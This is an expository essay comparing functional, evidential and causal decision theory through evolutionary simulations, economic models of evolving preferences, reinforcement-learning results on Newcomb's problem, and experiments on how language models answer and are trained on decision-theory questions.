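When signals were 60% accurate or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than causal agents. They began to win at about 65% accuracy. We can see why in a population where the cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common. An FDT agent that receives an FDT signal gets 4 if it defects. If it cooperates, it averages about 4.07 when signals are 65% accurate, but only 3.70 when they are 60% accurate.

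FDT also took over when Topper gave causal agents a large head start, but only with mutation. Without it, causal agents continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one. Because mutation assigns types at random, it moves agents from a large group into a small one even if neither is doing better. FDT agents gained their advantage only after there were enough of them to trust one another's signals.

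Topper's population had no impostors, meaning agents that always defect but give off the same signals as an FDT agent. In a population of FDT agents, an impostor would average 9.4, while FDT agents would average 6.7 with one another, so impostors would spread. As they became more common, FDT agents would stop trusting the signal and start to defect. FDT's success in this game therefore depends on a signal that impostors can't copy.

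The second game was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Let H be the large prize, L the small one and *p* the predictor's accuracy. An agent that would take one box on seeing both full averages *p*H + (1 − *p*)L, and an agent that would take both averages (1 − *p*)H + L. One-boxing is better when

*p* > H / (2H − L)

With Topper's prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, the predictor needs to be right only 52.6% of the time for one-boxing to earn more than two-boxing. If the small prize were half the large one, the threshold would be two thirds. At 99% accuracy, FDT spread so fast that after 200 generations it made no difference whether the whole population had started out causal. Topper then ran the game six times with random prizes and random accuracies above 50%, and FDT quickly took over in three runs. When the predictor is too inaccurate for one-boxing to earn more, FDT agents take both boxes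 and do as well as causal agents.

Topper's predictor forecasts what an agent will do, however the agent decides, so an agent that had bound itself to take one box, or that took one box out of habit, would earn as much as an FDT agent. But the causal agents in the simulation can't bind themselves, so the simulation doesn't test FDT against commitments.

In the third game, players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, between 0 and 100. A third of them guessed at random. FDT agents assumed that other FDT agents would guess as they did, while the causal agents ignored one another when estimating the average. In the first round, the causal agents would guess 23.68 and the FDT agents 21.05, which was exactly two thirds of the average. Topper concedes that the causal agents' reasoning is rather shallow. CDT allows an agent to estimate what similar agents will guess. If the causal agents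 had done so, both types would have guessed 20 and neither would have had an advantage.

### Evolving preferences

Economists have found that cooperation can evolve among players who all reason causally. In their models, each player does what best satisfies its preferences, but those preferences can differ from the payoffs that determine how many offspring it has. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2001) showed that if players can't see one another's preferences, evolution leads to a Nash equilibrium of the game in which payoffs are numbers of offspring, so everyone defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

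With Eddie Dekel, they later studied players who always, never or sometimes see one another's preferences (2007). If players always see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning no other strategy would give everyone more if they all used it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used before Topper's, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation.

To see why, suppose some players are "matchers", who like to do whatever the other player does and like mutual cooperation best. When two players meet, both see each other's preferences with probability *v*, and otherwise neither does. In a population of matchers, a defector gets 1 if its partner recognises it and 5 if not, so it averages 5 − 4*v*. Matchers get 3 from one another, so the defector does worse if *v* is more than one half.

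Matchers can enter a population of defectors much more easily. They defect unless they recognise each other, in which case they cooperate and get 3 instead of 1, so they do slightly better than defectors if *v* is above zero. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya likewise found that an inefficient outcome that is stable when preferences are hidden may become unstable if players have even a tiny chance of seeing them. Topper's FDT agents needed much better information because his signals could be wrong, whereas a player in this example either sees the truth or knows that it has seen nothing.

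Matchers reason causally but have unusual preferences, so evolution can favour cooperation without favouring FDT. A trait can spread if others can see it and treat its owner better because of it, whether the trait is a preference, a habit or a decision theory.

Cooperation can also evolve when players can't observe anything about each other, if they often meet their own type. Suppose each player meets its own type with probability *r*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A few cooperators among defectors average 3*r*, while the defectors get 1, so the cooperators spread if *r* is more than a third. A few defectors among cooperators average 5 − 4*r*, while the cooperators get 3, so the defectors die out if *r* is more than a half. An EDT agent would use the same thresholds when deciding whether to cooperate with a partial copy of itself.

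Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) found a general version of this result. When players can't see one another's preferences but tend to meet their own type, selection favours those who give some weight to what they would get if the other player acted as they do. The more often players meet their own type, the greater this weight. A player with such preferences behaves much like an agent that believes its choice is linked to the other player's, even if it doesn't believe this.

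### What learning algorithms find

Evolution selects among whole agents, but many learning algorithms compare the actions of a single agent. Comparing actions can favour two-boxing even when one-boxing would earn more.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates the reward from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries the others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the large prize is 10 and the small one 5. If the program takes one box with probability *x*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *x*, so one-boxing is worth 10*x* and two-boxing is worth 10*x* + 5.

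At any value of *x*, the program gets 5 more from two-boxing than from one-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. As *x* falls, the opaque box is full less often and both actions become less valuable. The program ends up always taking both boxes and getting 5, although it would have got 10 by always taking only the opaque box.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a program of this kind settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*. This means that every action the program takes is one of the best available, given that it is following that policy. In their Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. But in the case of the man fleeing Death, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy if Death can predict the odds but not the choice. In some other problems, the program never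 settles on a policy.

They suggest that self-driving cars could run into this problem. Suppose a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers don't know which to expect. The car may learn that careful driving is better because it prevents accidents. But once people know that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of them. Comparing the two kinds of day doesn't reveal this drawback because the car's reputation is the same on both.

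An agent that follows EDT can also learn to defect. DiGiovanni quotes an example from Scott Garrabrant in which such an agent plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that is about as powerful and tries to imitate it. The agent sometimes defects at random to explore. The opponent can't predict these random moves, so it cooperates, and the agent gets 5 instead of 3. The agent learns that defecting scores higher and does it more often. The opponent learns to expect this, and eventually both defect and get 1 each. EDT would recommend cooperating with a good imitator, but the agent learned about defection from the rounds in which the imitation failed.

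The researcher Vanessa Kosoy seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Commenting on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she argued that any reinforcement learner that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly will learn to one-box, because one-boxing gets it the money. She said this holds if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices. In that case, one-boxing now causes the predictor to fill later boxes, so a causal agent also has a reason to one-box.

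Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Two-boxing gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round. The agent should take one box unless it values a dollar in the next round at less than a thousandth of a dollar now. Kosoy agreed that the agent would learn to two-box if the predictor read only its source code and ignored its choices.

Demski asked what would happen in the last round. An agent that expects to meet no more predictors will take both boxes, and a predictor that has read its code can foresee this. The agent then has less reason to take one box in the round before, and its incentive can weaken in the same way in many earlier rounds.

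These results are compatible because the predictors respond to different things. The outcome depends mainly on whether the prediction changes when the learner tries something new.

| What the prediction depends on | What the learner compares | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| The choice itself, even when random | Actions | One-box |
| Past choices | Actions, including their effects on later rounds | One-box |
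| The current probability of each choice | Actions | Two-box |
| The current probability of each choice | Whole policies | One-box |

Bell and colleagues think the third case is realistic for AI systems, because someone who has a system's code may be able to predict the probability of each choice but not the outcome of a random choice. They suggest that learners could avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements a learner that allows for policy-dependent rewards in simple Newcomblike problems. The learner judges each option by the lowest expected reward among the possibilities it considers.

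Kosoy doubted that any agent could learn from experience to pay in counterfactual mugging, because an agent that sees tails never observes what the predictor would have done after heads. But if the agent can bind itself before each toss, it can observe which commitments earn more. It can then learn from experience to commit, but not to act as if it had committed when it hasn't.

When an overseer assigns the rewards, the overseer's decision theory can also affect the agent's behaviour. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get a high score from an overseer who bases the score on expected utility. The agent uses its own decision theory to choose an action, and the overseer uses theirs to calculate the expected utility of that action. Either theory may explain the agent's behaviour, depending on the situation. A developer could therefore train an agent to two-box or one-box without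 intending to teach it a decision theory.

### What language models say and what they do

Language models learn from text that includes this debate, and developers then train them further with rewards. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a set of questions about Newcomblike problems. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026), they found that models with greater general ability, and models that reasoned better about these problems, were more likely to one-box. The models they tested are now old, but researchers still use such questions. Epoch AI reports results on DTBench, which has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to one-box.

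*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test from June 2025, found that every model it tested took one box, though none mentioned FDT. One reader suspected that the models had picked this up from LessWrong, because some called the predictor "Omega", as people there do. In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that models still took one box and also chose to smoke in the lesion problem. Of FDT, CDT and the simplest version of EDT, only FDT recommends both choices.

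Researchers asked two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 100 times each which decision theory is correct, and every answer favored FDT.

A model that endorses FDT in conversation may not act on it. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons. Its pilot results suggested that models were less willing to cooperate with a twin than to take one box, although the two problems are similar.

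*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested models in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they typically defected. The researchers then told each pair of agents their similarity score, which was based on how each had behaved on separate tasks. Agents cooperated more as the score rose. EDT would recommend this, but it isn't strong evidence that the models were reasoning that way. They might have learned from human writing that people tend to favour those who resemble them.

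Training can also make models more sympathetic to CDT. In one experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The researchers sampled a group of answers, scored each by how well it did against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

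If a share *x* of the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores about 2*x* − 1 and a defecting one about 2*x*. Defecting always scores 1 more, so training favours it. But the average score is *x*, which falls from 1 to 0 as defection spreads. Bell and colleagues described the same trap. If the researchers had compared whole models, each playing against its own copies, a model that always cooperated would have scored 1 and a model that always defected would have scored 0.

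The training also made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The researchers had designed the experiment to make such an effect easy to produce. They thought it very unlikely that developers would train models on games this close to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, though other multi-agent training might have a weaker effect of the same kind.

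### Whether selection favours commitments nobody sees

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni considers two reasons capable agents might come to use FDT or another acausal theory. Agents that use such a theory might gain more resources, or good reasoning might lead agents to endorse one-boxing. He thinks neither is clearly true, because causal agents can get the same resources by making commitments, and we have no neutral measure by which one-boxing is the better choice.

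The answers from language models are weak evidence for the second possibility. More capable models were more likely to one-box, but their training data included people's arguments about these problems, and brief training was enough to shift Kimi's answers. Models trained on data that excluded the debate would provide better evidence.

On the first possibility, DiGiovanni argues that selection favours agents that others treat better after observing them, not agents that act as if they had influenced others when they had no chance to. Ely and Yilankaya's result supports this, because hidden preferences for cooperation don't survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma when players meet at random. Topper's FDT agents likewise gained nothing when signals were weak. The main exception is a population in which agents tend to meet their own type, where selection can favour cooperation that nobody predicted.

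DiGiovanni's argument is weaker if agents can't easily tell when others have observed them. Suppose one agent pays $1,000 to every driver who rescues it, while another pays only drivers who read its face first. If one driver in 50 doesn't look, the second agent saves an average of $20 per rescue. But drivers who do look may notice that it doesn't pay everyone. The $20 isn't worth it if the agent's chance of rescue falls by more than 0.002 percentage points when it values rescue at $1,000,000, or by more than 0.4 points when it values rescue at only $5,000.

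Selection could therefore favour an agent that always pays, even though paying the drivers who didn't look never helps it. But DiGiovanni expects selection to work against such a general habit where it is costly. An agent that always paid in counterfactual muggings could be easy to exploit, because anyone could claim to have tossed a coin and ask it for $100.
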